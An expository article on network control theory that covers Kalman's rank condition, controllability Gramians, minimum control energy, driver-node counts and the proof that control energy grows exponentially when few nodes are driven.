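# Exponential growth of control energy in networks steered through a few driver nodes

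## What it means to steer a network and what the input energy measures

Control theory studies how outside inputs change a system's course over time. In a large network, such as a power grid or the genes of a cell, an operator can usually act on only a few nodes and relies on the links to carry the effect to the rest. The operator wants to know whether this can bring all the nodes to chosen values, and how much input it would take. Engineers often measure that input by the *control energy*, the sum of the squared inputs. In principle, acting on a single well-placed node is enough to steer many linear networks. But the control energy can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, which makes large networks of this kind impractical to steer.

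### The model

Take a network of n nodes, each of which carries one number that changes over time. The number may stand for the traffic through a point on a communication network, the concentration of a gene-regulating protein or the opinion of one member of a group, to borrow examples from Liu and Barabási's *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2016). The list of all n numbers at time t is the *state*, x(t). The standard model is

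x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

Here A is a square table of link weights. The entry in row i and column j is the share of node j's value that arrives at node i one step later. A zero means there is no link, and a negative entry means that a positive value at node j lowers the value at node i. The list u(t) holds the inputs at time t, and B determines which nodes receive them. A node that receives an input directly is a *driver node*. All other nodes change only through their incoming links. In the continuous-time version, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the right-hand side gives the values' rate of change instead of the next values.

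The model is linear, so doubling the input doubles the response, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Few real networks are linear everywhere, but a linear model often describes small deviations from a resting point well. Liu and Barabási give the example of a stick balanced on a palm, whose equations are approximately linear while the stick is nearly upright.

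### Stable, symmetric, normal and non-normal networks

With no input, each step multiplies the state by A. For most states, this changes both the size and the proportions among the nodes. An *eigenvector* of A is a state whose proportions stay the same. One step multiplies it by a single number λ, its *eigenvalue*, so t steps multiply it by λ to the power t. If every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, every state decays to zero and the network is *stable*. In continuous time, stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part.

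A network is symmetric if each link has the same weight in both directions. Its eigenvectors are then perpendicular to each other. Any network with perpendicular eigenvectors is *normal*, which means that AAᵀ = AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. Some normal networks are not symmetric, such as a ring in which every node passes the same share of its value to the next node and nothing back.

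In a *non-normal* network the eigenvectors are not perpendicular, and even a stable one can amplify a disturbance before it dies out. Suppose node 1 keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and also receives twice the value of node 2, while node 2 keeps half of its own. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so the network is stable. If it starts at (0, 1), node 1 rises to 2, 2.8 and 3.02 before it turns around, and it takes about forty steps to fall below 0.1. This happens because the starting state is the sum of two eigenvectors, (5, 0) and (−5, 1), whose first components cancel. The second eigenvector's contribution shrinks faster than the first's, so they no longer cancel and node 1 grows. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through the general two-variable case. In a stable normal network, the eigenvectors are perpendicular and cannot cancel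 this way, so the length of the state never rises.

The *eigenvector condition number* measures how far a network is from normal. It is the largest factor by which the matrix of eigenvectors stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. It equals 1 for a normal network when the eigenvectors are scaled to length one, and about 10 for the two-node network above.

Non-normal networks are common. Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti (2018), in *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks*, measured directed networks from biology, transport, communication and social life on an index that runs from 0 for a normal network to 1. A food web in the cypress wetlands of Florida scored 1.00, and the links among American election blogs of 2004 scored 0.98. Chicago's road network, where most streets run both ways, scored 0.19. Networks with high scores tended to be hierarchical, with most links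 running from one rank to the next, few links back and few closed loops. The sharpest results on control energy hold for normal or nearly normal networks, so they may not apply to many real ones.

### Which states the driver nodes can reach

Start the network at rest, with every node at zero. After one step the state is Bu(0). After two it is Bu(1) + ABu(0), because the first input has had time to travel over one link. After T steps it is

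x(T) = Bu(T−1) + ABu(T−2) + … + A^(T−1)Bu(0).

The operator chooses the inputs freely, so the reachable states are all the linear combinations of the columns of the blocks B, AB, A²B and so on. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, a standard result on matrices, the n-th power of A is a linear combination of the lower powers, so the blocks after the first n add no new states. A state that cannot be reached in n steps therefore cannot be reached in more.

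It follows that the network is *controllable*, meaning that some input can bring it from any state to any other, exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B] has rank n, that is, when n of its columns are linearly independent. This is *Kalman's rank condition*, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. The same test works in continuous time.

A network in which a hub feeds two leaves, with no other links, is not controllable if the hub is the only driver node. Each leaf's state is a fixed multiple of the hub's state one step earlier, so the ratio between the leaves never changes and no input can set them independently. Adding a second input at either leaf makes the network controllable. In the Stanford University lecture *IntroToLinearDynamicalSystems-Lecture19*, Boyd remarks that most failures of controllability result from some such symmetry, often one that people notice only afterwards.

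A column counts towards the rank however short it is. A network therefore passes the test whether the signal reaches the last node at full strength or at a billionth of it. Liu and Barabási point out that rounding errors can swamp such small entries in a large network, which makes the test fragile on a computer. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparsity in control problems* that a system that is technically controllable "may require absurdly large inputs".

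### The cheapest way to a target

Suppose the network is controllable and the operator wants to bring it from rest to the state x in T steps, with T long enough for every state to be reachable. If u is the vector of inputs from all T steps, stacked latest first, and C is the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(T−1)B], the operator needs Cu = x. Usually many choices of u satisfy this equation. The control energy of u is the sum of its squared entries, uᵀu, and the task is to find the u that minimizes it.

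The key object is the *controllability Gramian*,

W = CCᵀ = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + A^(T−1)BBᵀ(Aᵀ)^(T−1).

The matrix W = CCᵀ depends on the links, the driver nodes and the time allowed, but not on the target. Because C has rank n, W has an inverse. The input list u* = CᵀW⁻¹x reaches the target, since Cu* = CCᵀW⁻¹x = x.

To see that nothing cheaper does, take any other list that reaches x and write it as u* + d. Both lists end at x, so Cd = 0: the extra input d pushes the nodes about in ways that cancel by time T. The energy of the second list is

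u*ᵀu* + 2u*ᵀd + dᵀd,

and the middle term vanishes, because u*ᵀd = xᵀW⁻¹Cd = 0. What remains is the energy of u* plus something that is never negative. Boyd calls the wasteful alternatives a "joyride". The minimum itself is

u*ᵀu* = xᵀW⁻¹CCᵀW⁻¹x = **xᵀW⁻¹x**.

If the network starts from some other state x(0), the formula still holds once the operator replaces x by x − Aᵀ⁽ᵗⁱᵐᵉˢ⁾x(0)

The superscript T means that A acts T times on the starting state. The input must produce the difference between the target state and the state the network would have reached without any input.

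Allowing more time never increases the energy needed to reach a target from rest, because each further step adds a term to W that is zero or positive in every direction. Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, a set of Stanford slides, gives a two-node example with eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.8. Reaching (1, 1) takes an energy of about 9.2 in two steps, 5.7 in three and 4.4 in four. With unlimited time the energy levels off near 1.8, because the nodes of a stable network decay toward rest and the input has to counteract that decay. In an unstable network, the network's own dynamics can carry the state away from rest. Boyd gives the example of a system whose values grow by 1 percent at every step, so a tiny input can move the state any distance if it is applied early enough.

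For a stable network, the sum for W converges as T grows, and many papers use this limit, which removes the deadline from the problem. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum and the formula xᵀW⁻¹x stays the same. The operator can then drive the network to any reachable state in as short a time as they want, but a shorter time requires a larger input.

### Cheap and expensive directions

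The states an operator can reach with one unit of control energy are those for which xᵀW⁻¹x is at most 1. They fill an ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened ball) centred on the rest state. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of W, not those of A, and Stanford University's *Controllability and Observability* (2001) includes a short proof that the half-length of each axis is the square root of the matching eigenvalue of W. The same input energy moves the network much farther along a long axis than along a short one, so a very flat ellipsoid means that some combinations of node values are nearly unreachable even though the network is controllable.

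*Network Design for Controllability Metrics* (Becker, Pequito and colleagues, 2019) defines two common summary numbers. The *worst-case energy* is the minimum energy for the target of length one that requires the most, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared node values. It equals one over the smallest eigenvalue of W, and the target that requires it lies along the shortest axis. The *average energy* is the mean of the minimum energy over all targets of length one, weighting all directions equally. It equals the trace of W⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by n.

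The average energy is at least the worst-case energy divided by n, the number of nodes. The average is the trace of W⁻¹ divided by n. That trace is the sum of one over each eigenvalue of W, and the worst-case energy is one of the terms. If the worst-case energy is a trillion in a network of a hundred nodes, the average is at least ten billion.

Some authors use the trace of W as a score, which is easier to optimise but riskier, because the long axes dominate the trace and it can be large even when the shortest axis has almost no length. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, found that driver nodes chosen by this score are often a poor choice as measured by worst-case energy.

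### A network of two nodes

A two-node network, the smallest case of an example from Pasqualetti and colleagues, illustrates these ideas. Node 1 takes the input. Node 2 receives half of node 1's value one step later, and there are no other links. The network starts from rest, and the operator has two steps to steer it. At the end, node 1 holds the second input, u(1), and node 2 holds half of the first, u(0)/2.

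The columns of the controllability matrix, B = (1, 0) and AB = (0, 1/2), are independent, so the network is controllable. The Gramian W is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/4, so W⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The minimum energy to reach a target (x₁, x₂) is x₁² + 4x₂².

| Target | First input | Second input | Control energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |

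For states of length one, the worst-case energy is 4 and the average is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The 5 in the last row exceeds the worst case because (1, 1) is longer than one; scaled to length one, it requires 2.5. The states reachable with at most one unit of energy form an ellipse that extends 1 along node 1's axis and 1/2 along node 2's. More time would not reduce these energies, because an input leaves the network after two steps.

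The weak link alone accounts for the energy needed to move node 2. If the link's weight were 1/10 instead of 1/2, moving node 2 to the value 1 would take an input of 10 and an energy of 100, but the wiring diagram and the result of Kalman's test would not change.

Controllability and minimum energy both concern the state at one chosen moment, and the network may not be able to stay in that state afterward. One step after the network reaches (1, 1), for example, node 2 falls to 1/2 whatever the operator does. A constant input can hold only states in which node 2 has half the value of node 1.

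### Energy as a measure of input

The squared input is called "energy" because in some systems, such as a simple circuit driven by a voltage, it is proportional to energy. In other systems the name is a convention. Liu and Barabási contrast the circuit with a rocket, whose fuel use scales with the size of the thrust rather than its square, and they interpret the quantity as effort in biological and social systems. Boyd tells students that the name "minimum energy" is, "generally speaking, a lie", because few real problems call for minimising a sum of squares. The sum of squares is popular in good part because it leads to a formula as simple as xᵀW⁻¹x.

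A control energy of 100 may come from one input of 10 or a hundred inputs of 1, and those could have very different prices. The number is not in joules or dollars, and it depends on the units used for the nodes. Recording node 2 of the example in units half as large doubles its readings, turns W into the identity matrix and lowers the worst-case energy from 4 to 1, though the network itself has not changed. Control energies can therefore be compared only if the units of the nodes and inputs are held fixed.

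## 1960 to 2013: from whether a network can be steered to what it costs

### Kalman's yes-or-no question

Before about 1960, engineers could design a controller for a particular machine but had no general test of whether any input could steer it where they wanted. Kalman provided one in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960). He called a state controllable if some input brings the system from that state to rest in a finite time, and a system completely controllable if all its states are controllable. The idea grew out of a 1954 remark that a suitable digital controller can bring the error of a linear system to exactly zero in finitely many steps. For systems with one input, Kalman proved that the independence test on B, AB, A²B and so on is necessary and sufficient for complete controllability. He noted that the mathematician Lev Pontryagin had used the same condition as a technical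 requirement, without this interpretation. Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) dates the first deliberate steps towards a formal theory to 1959.

Kalman's 1960 definition of controllability concerns returning a system to rest. Gilbert (1963) quoted it in the wider form now usual, which concerns steering a system from any state to any other. For a linear system in continuous time, the two versions always agree on whether the system is controllable, but the energies required can be very different. Given enough time, an operator can bring a stable network to rest with almost no energy, but pushing it away from rest takes more.

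Kalman's paper contains an early result on limited inputs. If the input may never exceed 1 in size, the operator can still bring to rest every part of a controllable system that does not grow by itself. But the same limit restricts which states the operator can reach from rest. In the two-node network with a link of weight 1/2, an input of at most 1 can never lift node 2 above 1/2.

In 1963, Kalman, Yu-Chi Ho and Kumpati Narendra published *Controllability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, which used the Gramian W to measure the least energy a transfer requires, xᵀW⁻¹x. Physicists began to apply this formula to large networks almost fifty years later. In between, much of the work on networks dealt with whether a network could be steered at all.

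### Controllability from the wiring alone

Kalman's test requires the link weights, which nobody knows accurately for most large networks. In 1974 the engineer C.-T. Lin worked out how much can be determined without them by treating each entry of A and B as either a fixed zero, where there is no link, or a free number. A network is *structurally controllable* if at least one choice of the free numbers passes Kalman's test.

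If a network can be steered with one choice of link weights, it can be steered with almost any other. Steering fails only when certain determinants are all zero, and each determinant is a polynomial in the weights. A polynomial that is nonzero for one choice of weights is nonzero for almost every choice, so weights drawn at random fail with probability zero. Liu and Barabási give an example in which driver node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, which also feed each other. If aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from node j to node i, steering fails only when a₃₂a₂₁² = a₂₃a₃₁². This happens, for instance, when all four weights are equal, so failures may be less rare in networks built to a regular pattern.

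Lin's theorem gives two conditions that you can check on the wiring diagram. Every node must lie on a path that starts at an input, and every group of nodes must have at least as many direct sources (nodes or inputs) as it has members. A hub that feeds two leaves breaks the second condition, because the hub is the only source for both leaves.

### Counting driver nodes

Lin's conditions check whether a given set of driver nodes is sufficient, but finding the smallest sufficient set by trying every combination takes about 2^N tests in a network of N nodes. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási proved that solving a well-known problem in graph theory finds this set far faster.

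Their method looks for a *matching*, a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing link in the set, so the chosen links form separate paths and closed loops. The first node of each path has no incoming link in the set and needs its own signal, which then travels down the path. Any loop can take its signal from one of the existing inputs. The number of independent signals the network needs is N minus the number of links in the largest possible matching, or one if that difference is zero. A chain of nodes needs one signal. A hub with links to many leaves needs as many signals as it has leaves, because the matching can include only one of those links, which leaves the hub and all but one of the leaves needing their own signals.

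Liu and colleagues applied this to 37 real networks. The share of nodes that needed their own signal ranged from about 1 percent to more than 96 percent.

| Network | Nodes | Share needing their own signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger map) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 54.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
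| Trust links on Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

The number of driver nodes depended mostly on how many links enter and leave each node, and hardly at all on where those links go. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept each node's link counts, the share of driver nodes in the larger yeast map stayed at 96.5 percent. It fell to 8.3 percent when they rewired the links without keeping those counts. Sparse networks with a few large hubs needed the most driver nodes, though the hubs were seldom among them.

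Within months, Müller and Schuppert challenged the figure for gene regulation, which was about 80 percent across several maps. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* (2011), they pointed out that biologists already turn one type of cell into another by raising the activity of one to five genes. Liu and colleagues answered that this is a much smaller task than full control, because the cell only has to move between a few stable patterns of gene activity, not reach every possible combination. They also conceded that the maps were badly incomplete. If there were ten times as many regulatory links as were known, their theory would put the share at about 11 percent, and genes that regulate themselves would lower it further.

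### One signal is enough once nodes have their own dynamics

In *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) centred their criticism on the 2011 model's treatment of self-links. The model put zeros on the diagonal of A unless the network data listed a self-link. In continuous time, a zero there means that a node holds its value unless a neighbour or an input changes it. But proteins degrade and neurons return to a baseline, so most real nodes should have a nonzero entry, which is mathematically a self-link. If every node has one, the self-links form a perfect matching, with each node matched to itself, and the model's count of driver nodes drops to one for every network.

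Cowan and colleagues did not dispute the 2011 theorem. They allowed that zeros on the diagonal can be reasonable when the operator acts much faster than the nodes' own dynamics. But they noted that a network without self-links cannot be stable in continuous time, because its eigenvalues add up to zero and so cannot all have negative real parts. This seems a serious objection for food webs, power grids and cells, since the 2011 percentages rest on a modelling assumption that few of those systems satisfy.

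The single signal may still have to go to many nodes. Cowan and colleagues connect it to all n nodes in their simplest proof, so the network has n driver nodes if every node that receives an input directly counts as one. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) had already warned that the number of signals can differ from the number of nodes that receive them. In Cowan and colleagues' second proof, the signal needs to go directly only to a smallest set of nodes from which paths lead to all the others. That set is one node if every node can reach every other.

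One shared signal can be enough to control a network, but the energy required can make this impractical. Suppose two unlinked nodes receive the same input, and at each step one keeps 0.5 of its value and the other keeps 0.49. Because they respond slightly differently, the network passes Kalman's test. To bring them from rest to 1 and −1 in two steps, the operator must apply an input of 200 and then one of −99. The control energy is 49,801, and even with unlimited time it would be about 17,000. With a separate input at each node, it would be at most 2.

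Cowan and colleagues made the same point more generally. They wrote that almost every system is controllable, so the useful question is whether it is "almost uncontrollable", meaning that some states can be reached only with excessively large inputs. In practice, engineers treat such states as unreachable and use the Gramian to identify them. A single input also cannot hold several quantities at separately chosen values, because that takes at least one independent input per quantity.

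Researchers still count driver nodes. Pickard, Mao and Chen (2026), in *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs*, extend Lin's two conditions to hypergraphs, in which one link can join three or more nodes. Such a link can represent two species whose effect on each other depends on a third. The equations are nonlinear because they contain products of node values. Pickard and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of driver nodes and choose the nodes with an algorithm that starts from a matching. They test the algorithm on hypergraphs of up to thousands of nodes. As in 1974, the approach is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the interaction strengths. But control energy depends on those strengths, so it can't be calculated from a count of driver nodes.

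### How much energy is needed

In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) studied control energy in the kind of network that the matching studies had made popular. They mostly considered symmetric networks with one driver node and asked how much energy it takes to bring the network from a given starting state to rest by a deadline. Per unit of squared length of the starting state, the minimum energy lies between one over the largest eigenvalue of a Gramian adapted to this task and one over the smallest. For the reverse task, from rest to a target, the upper bound is the worst-case energy.

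When the deadline T is short, the lower bound on the control energy is about 1/T, which is the energy needed to correct the driver node alone. The upper bound falls much more steeply as T increases, roughly as T to the power −36 in an example with 20 nodes. When the deadline is long, each bound either levels off or falls towards zero, depending on whether the network's own dynamics carry the state towards the target.

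The two bounds are far apart because most entries of the Gramian are small, which leaves it nearly singular. Its smallest eigenvalue is positive, as controllability requires, but tiny. Yan and colleagues derived a formula for the lower bound from the network's matrix. They computed examples of the upper bound but had no law for how it grows with the number of nodes. In their supplement, they describe estimating the smallest eigenvalue as "difficult, if not impossible".

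Part of the reason some networks take so much energy to steer is that nodes in similar positions respond to the driver in similar ways, and separating them takes a lot of input. A hub can therefore be a poor driver, because many of the other nodes are in similar positions relative to it. Random networks with a few large hubs had a much higher upper bound on control energy than random networks with evenly spread links. When one signal fed several nodes at once, adding a well-connected node to the group could raise the upper bound drastically, even though the signal then acted directly on more of the network.

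Yan and colleagues also explained geometrically why steering takes so much energy. An input that acts on one node affects the rest only through the links, so the network has to follow what they call "highly circuitous, though smooth, routes" through state space. They drew one such route for a two-node network in which node 1 receives the input and its value sets the rate at which node 2 changes. The network starts at (1, 0.5) and has to reach (0, 0) within one unit of time. Both values need to fall, but node 2 rises while node 1 is positive. So the input has to push node 1 below zero, keep it there until node 2 has come down, and then bring node 1 back up to zero.

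### The jump at 20 percent

Sun and Motter (2013) made the most direct test of practical control in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*. They asked whether a computer could find a working input even in the easiest setting, a linear network with exactly known weights and no noise.

Sun and Motter's main experiments used random networks of 100 to 300 nodes, with an average of ten neighbours per node. Links ran both ways with equal weight, every node had a self-link, and all the weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. By Kalman's test, one driver node is enough to control almost every such network. They chose driver nodes at random, each with its own input, and used the Gramian formula to compute the lowest-energy route from a starting state to a target in one unit of time. They counted a run as successful if the computed end state lay within 10⁻⁶ of the target.

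With few driver nodes, every run failed. The success rate rose sharply from zero to nearly one when about 20 percent of the nodes were drivers, and the rise was more abrupt in larger networks. Sun and Motter call this the *numerical controllability transition*. Choosing the most connected or least connected nodes as drivers barely changed where the transition occurred. In networks with large hubs, it began at about the same fraction of drivers but was more gradual.

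The cause was the near-singular Gramian. Let γ be its smallest eigenvalue divided by its largest. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so its relative errors are about 10⁻¹⁶. Inverting the Gramian can magnify these errors by a factor of 1/γ, and the computed end state then misses the target by roughly 10⁻¹⁶/γ. To keep the miss within 10⁻⁶, γ has to be above about 10⁻¹⁰. The simulations agreed with this estimate. Since γ shrank exponentially as Sun and Motter removed driver nodes, adding or removing a few drivers was enough to change whether the end state landed within 10⁻⁶ of the target.

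The jump is therefore sudden largely because of the pass mark. The Gramian improves steadily as drivers are added, and a looser tolerance or more digits would put the jump at a smaller share of drivers. The 20 percent figure applies to these networks, this deadline, 16 digits and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so it shouldn't be assumed to hold for a power grid or a company. A run could also count as a success even if it needed a great deal of energy. If the largest eigenvalue of the Gramian is near 1, a successful run with a γ of 10⁻¹⁰ would have a worst-case energy of about ten billion.

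### A perfect Kalman matrix and a nearly singular Gramian

Sun and Motter checked the Kalman matrix of these networks and found that its numerical rank was full by a wide margin. They also gave the example of a chain 1 → 2 → … → n in continuous time, with no self-links, every weight equal to 1, and the input applied to node 1. Each later node's rate of change equals the value of the node before it. The Kalman matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B] is then the identity matrix, which is as well-conditioned as a matrix can be.

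The Gramian is another matter. A short unit pulse at node 1 gives node i the value τ^(i−1)/(i−1)! after a time τ. Multiplying these responses in pairs and integrating up to the deadline T gives the Gramian's entries, apart from signs that depend on convention:

W_ij = T^(i+j−1) / [(i+j−1)(i−1)!(j−1)!].

For T = 1 and ten nodes, the smallest eigenvalue is only about 10⁻²² of the largest. This chain is simple enough for an exact calculation of the energy. To set the last node to 1 and have all the others at zero at time 1, the operator needs a control energy of

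(2n−1) × [(2n−2)!/(n−1)!]².

The energy is 12 for two nodes, 720 for three, about 25 million for five and about 6 × 10²¹ for ten. It grows this fast partly because little of the signal reaches the last node. With ten nodes, a unit pulse at node 1 gives the tenth a value of only 1/362,880 after one unit of time. If the other nine nodes could end anywhere, the energy would be about 2.5 × 10¹². The remaining factor of more than two billion comes from having to bring them back to zero, which is hard because successive nodes respond so similarly.

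The same network, with the same weights, takes little energy to control in discrete time. Each node passes its whole value to the next at every step, so the operator can feed in the desired values in order. In a chain of n nodes, reaching any target of norm 1 in n steps takes energy of exactly 1, whatever the value of n. The Kalman matrix is the identity in both discrete and continuous time, so it does not indicate how much energy continuous-time control requires.

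### Long routes to nearby targets

Sun and Motter also proved that the detours Yan and colleagues had drawn are unavoidable, even when the target is very close. They used the same two-node network, in which node 2 can fall only while node 1 is negative. Suppose that node 1 is at 1 and the target differs from the present state only in a slightly lower value of node 2. Node 1 then has to travel from 1 to below zero and back to 1, a distance of more than 2, even if node 2 has to fall by only a millionth. Similarly, a driver whose car is rolling forward has to reverse and then speed up again to be one centimetre further back at the same speed.

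The same argument applies to any network with a node that receives no control input. That node's rate of change depends only on its own value and those of the other nodes. If the rate is positive at the start, the node can finish lower only if the network first passes through states where the rate is negative. So from almost every starting state, some nearby targets have no short route. The exception is a network that starts at rest, where halving the distance to the target also halves the length of the route, although the route may still be far longer than the distance.

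When Sun and Motter moved the target closer in random networks of 100 nodes with 25 drivers, the average length of the least-energy route stayed almost the same, provided the network did not start from rest. Routes were much longer with fewer drivers. For targets at a distance of 0.01, the average length was about 100,000 with 15 drivers and, in the version of the paper that *Physical Review Letters* accepted, a million with five. Both numbers are rough at best, because they come from the range in which the computed inputs missed their targets. The result for 25 drivers is more reliable, and the proof does not depend on numerical computation.

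A route of this length would also take most real systems out of the region where a linear model describes them well.

### What more digits would and would not cure

Sun and Motter concluded that higher numerical precision would not make control with few drivers work. In the accepted version of their paper, they wrote that no realistic increase in precision would overcome the limit. In another version, they wrote less strongly that it "cannot be easily overcome". They argued that γ falls exponentially as drivers are removed, while the smallest γ a computer can handle falls only in proportion to its rounding error.

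This is too strong as a claim about computation. Each extra digit makes the rounding error ten times smaller, so the smallest workable γ falls exponentially with the number of digits. If γ shrinks by a constant factor with each driver removed, the number of digits needed grows only linearly. Going from 16 digits to 32 would shift the jump by a limited amount, and perhaps that is what Sun and Motter meant by "realistic". But software that calculates with thousands of digits is free and widely used. Even the continuous-time chain, an extreme case, would need only about 1,600 digits at 300 nodes. Inverting a matrix of that size requires tens of millions of multiplications, which would take minutes at 1,600 digits. The chain's inverse also has an exact formula, which avoids rounding altogether.

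So the failed runs would succeed with exact arithmetic. The computer would find the right input for any network that passes Kalman's test, even with a single driver, and the jump at 20 percent would disappear. Sun and Motter proposed calling a network controllable in practice only if its Gramian has full rank numerically. That definition makes controllability depend on the precision of the software as well as on the network.

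Computing with more digits would not change the energy or the length of the route. In the ten-node chain, 6 × 10²¹ is the exact minimum and does not come from rounding error. The input would also still have to be delivered. Spread over one unit of time, that energy means a typical input of about 77 billion, most of whose effects have to cancel. If the device that applies it is accurate to one part in a billion, node 1 may end up as far as 77 from zero, when the aim was to move the last node by 1. The weights would have to be known with similar precision, and nobody knows the weights of a real network to twenty digits, let alone 1,600. Sun and Motter compare their limit to the impossibility of long-range prediction in chaotic systems. The comparison is a good one because there too a computer can carry as many digits as one likes, but the measurements do not supply them.

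In this chain, whose nodes do not decay, allowing more time lowers the energy. The energy needed to move the last of ten nodes falls as 1/T¹⁹, so increasing the time from one unit to ten reduces it from 6 × 10²¹ to about 590. In a stable network, the reduction levels off. Sun and Motter's experiments all had a deadline of one unit, so they could not show whether a stable network with few drivers still needs a lot of energy when there is no deadline. Pasqualetti and colleagues were already working on a proof that it often does.

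## 2013 and 2014: the proof that energy grows exponentially when the number of drivers is fixed

### A chain of half-weight links

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo posted their proof in August 2013 as *Controllability Metrics and Algorithms for Complex Networks*. That version covered stable networks with symmetric links. The 2014 journal version extended the theorem to many asymmetric networks and won a best-paper award from the IEEE Control Systems Society in 2016.

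Their opening example, which needs no theorem, is a chain of n nodes in discrete time with a driver at one end. At each time step, each node receives half the value of the node before it and keeps none of its own value. With n = 2, this is the two-node network whose worst-case energy is 4.

A unit input arrives at node i with size (1/2)^(i−1) and moves on one step later. Inputs from different steps sit at different nodes, so W is diagonal, with entries 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on down to 1/4^(n−1). The worst-case energy is therefore 4^(n−1), which is needed to bring the last node to 1 and all the others to zero. This energy is about 262,000 for ten nodes and 2.7 × 10¹¹ for 20. In the 20-node chain, the operator has to apply an input of 524,288 to move the last node by 1. As with two nodes, a later deadline doesn't reduce the energy.

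Adding a second driver at node 11 of the 20-node chain lowers the worst-case energy to about 262,000, the same as for ten nodes with one driver. With k evenly spaced drivers, where k divides n, the energy is 4^(n/k−1). It depends only on the number of nodes per driver, so 1,000 nodes with 100 drivers need the same energy as ten nodes with one.

The energy grows only because the links are weak; in the discrete-time chain with weights of 1, it stayed at 1. But for symmetric networks, the theorem largely rules out the possibility that exponential growth depends on a special choice of weights.

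### The proof for stable symmetric networks

A target state consists of n numbers, and with k drivers the operator can choose only k numbers per step. To be able to reach every target, the operator therefore needs at least n/k steps of inputs. In a stable network, the effect of the earliest inputs has mostly decayed by the deadline, so those inputs have to be very large.

To make this exact, let λ be the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue of A, and let s = ⌈n/k⌉ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then:

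1. Over the last s steps the operator chooses sk numbers, which is fewer than n. The matrix [B, AB, …, A^(s−1)B] has sk columns, so they cannot span all n dimensions. Some state x of length one is perpendicular to every column, and the last s inputs contribute nothing in its direction. In other words, the Gramian for s steps is singular.
2. Earlier inputs do contribute. An input that has been in the network for τ steps adds to xᵀWx the squared length of Bᵀ(Aᵀ)^τ x. In a symmetric network, τ steps shrink every vector by a factor of at least λ^τ, and Bᵀ merely picks out the driver nodes' entries. The term is therefore at most λ^(2τ).
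3. Adding these terms from τ = s onwards gives a geometric series whose sum is λ^(2s)/(1 − λ²). The smallest eigenvalue of W is the lowest value of xᵀWx over all states of length one, so it cannot exceed this sum.

The worst-case energy is one over that eigenvalue. It is therefore at least

**(1 − λ²) / λ^(2(⌈n/k⌉−1))**.

A shorter deadline only removes terms from the series, so the bound holds for every deadline, and even with unlimited time. This settles the question of long deadlines that Sun and Motter's experiments left open. The bound does not depend on numerical precision and holds for any choice of k driver nodes, including the best one.

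For a symmetric network of 100 nodes with λ = 0.9 and one driver, the exponent is 2 × 99 = 198, and the worst-case energy is at least 0.19/0.9¹⁹⁸, or about 2.2 × 10⁸. Each additional node multiplies this bound by 1/0.81, or about 1.23, so the bound doubles roughly every three nodes. The average energy is at least a hundredth of the worst-case energy, so it is at least about 2.2 million.

| Driver nodes | 100 nodes | 200 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
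|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 2 | 5,800 | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 5 | 10 | 700 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 1.3 | 10 | 2.2 × 10⁸ |

The entries are lower bounds on the worst-case energy. The value 2.2 × 10⁸ appears wherever there are 100 nodes per driver.

The lower bound of 1.3 in the bottom row is of little use, because it leaves open whether ten drivers can steer 100 nodes with little energy. Even with a driver at every node, the worst-case energy is at least 1 minus the square of the smallest eigenvalue in absolute value, which is about 1 if any eigenvalue is close to zero.

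The claim of exponential growth also requires λ to stay a fixed distance below 1 as the network grows, a condition Pasqualetti and colleagues state in the first version. If λ were 1 − 1/n, for example, λ^(2n) would settle near 0.14 and the bound would not grow.

### The general theorem

The bound above treats every eigenvalue as if it were as large as the largest. Most are usually smaller, and the parts of the state associated with them decay faster. The journal version uses this faster decay and also drops the requirement that the links be symmetric.

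Suppose that A has n independent eigenvectors, and let κ be its eigenvector condition number. Choose any number μ below 1 that is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue in magnitude, and let n_μ be the number of eigenvalues whose magnitude is at most μ. Then the smallest eigenvalue of W is at most

**κ² μ^(2(⌈n_μ/k⌉−1)) / (1 − μ²)**.

The proof describes the state by how much of each eigenvector it contains instead of by its node values. Each of these n coordinates evolves separately and is multiplied by its own eigenvalue at every step. The n_μ coordinates whose eigenvalues are at most μ behave like a smaller network with k inputs, so the previous argument applies to them with n_μ in place of n. Some direction among these coordinates receives nothing from the inputs in the last ⌈n_μ/k⌉ − 1 steps and very little from earlier ones.

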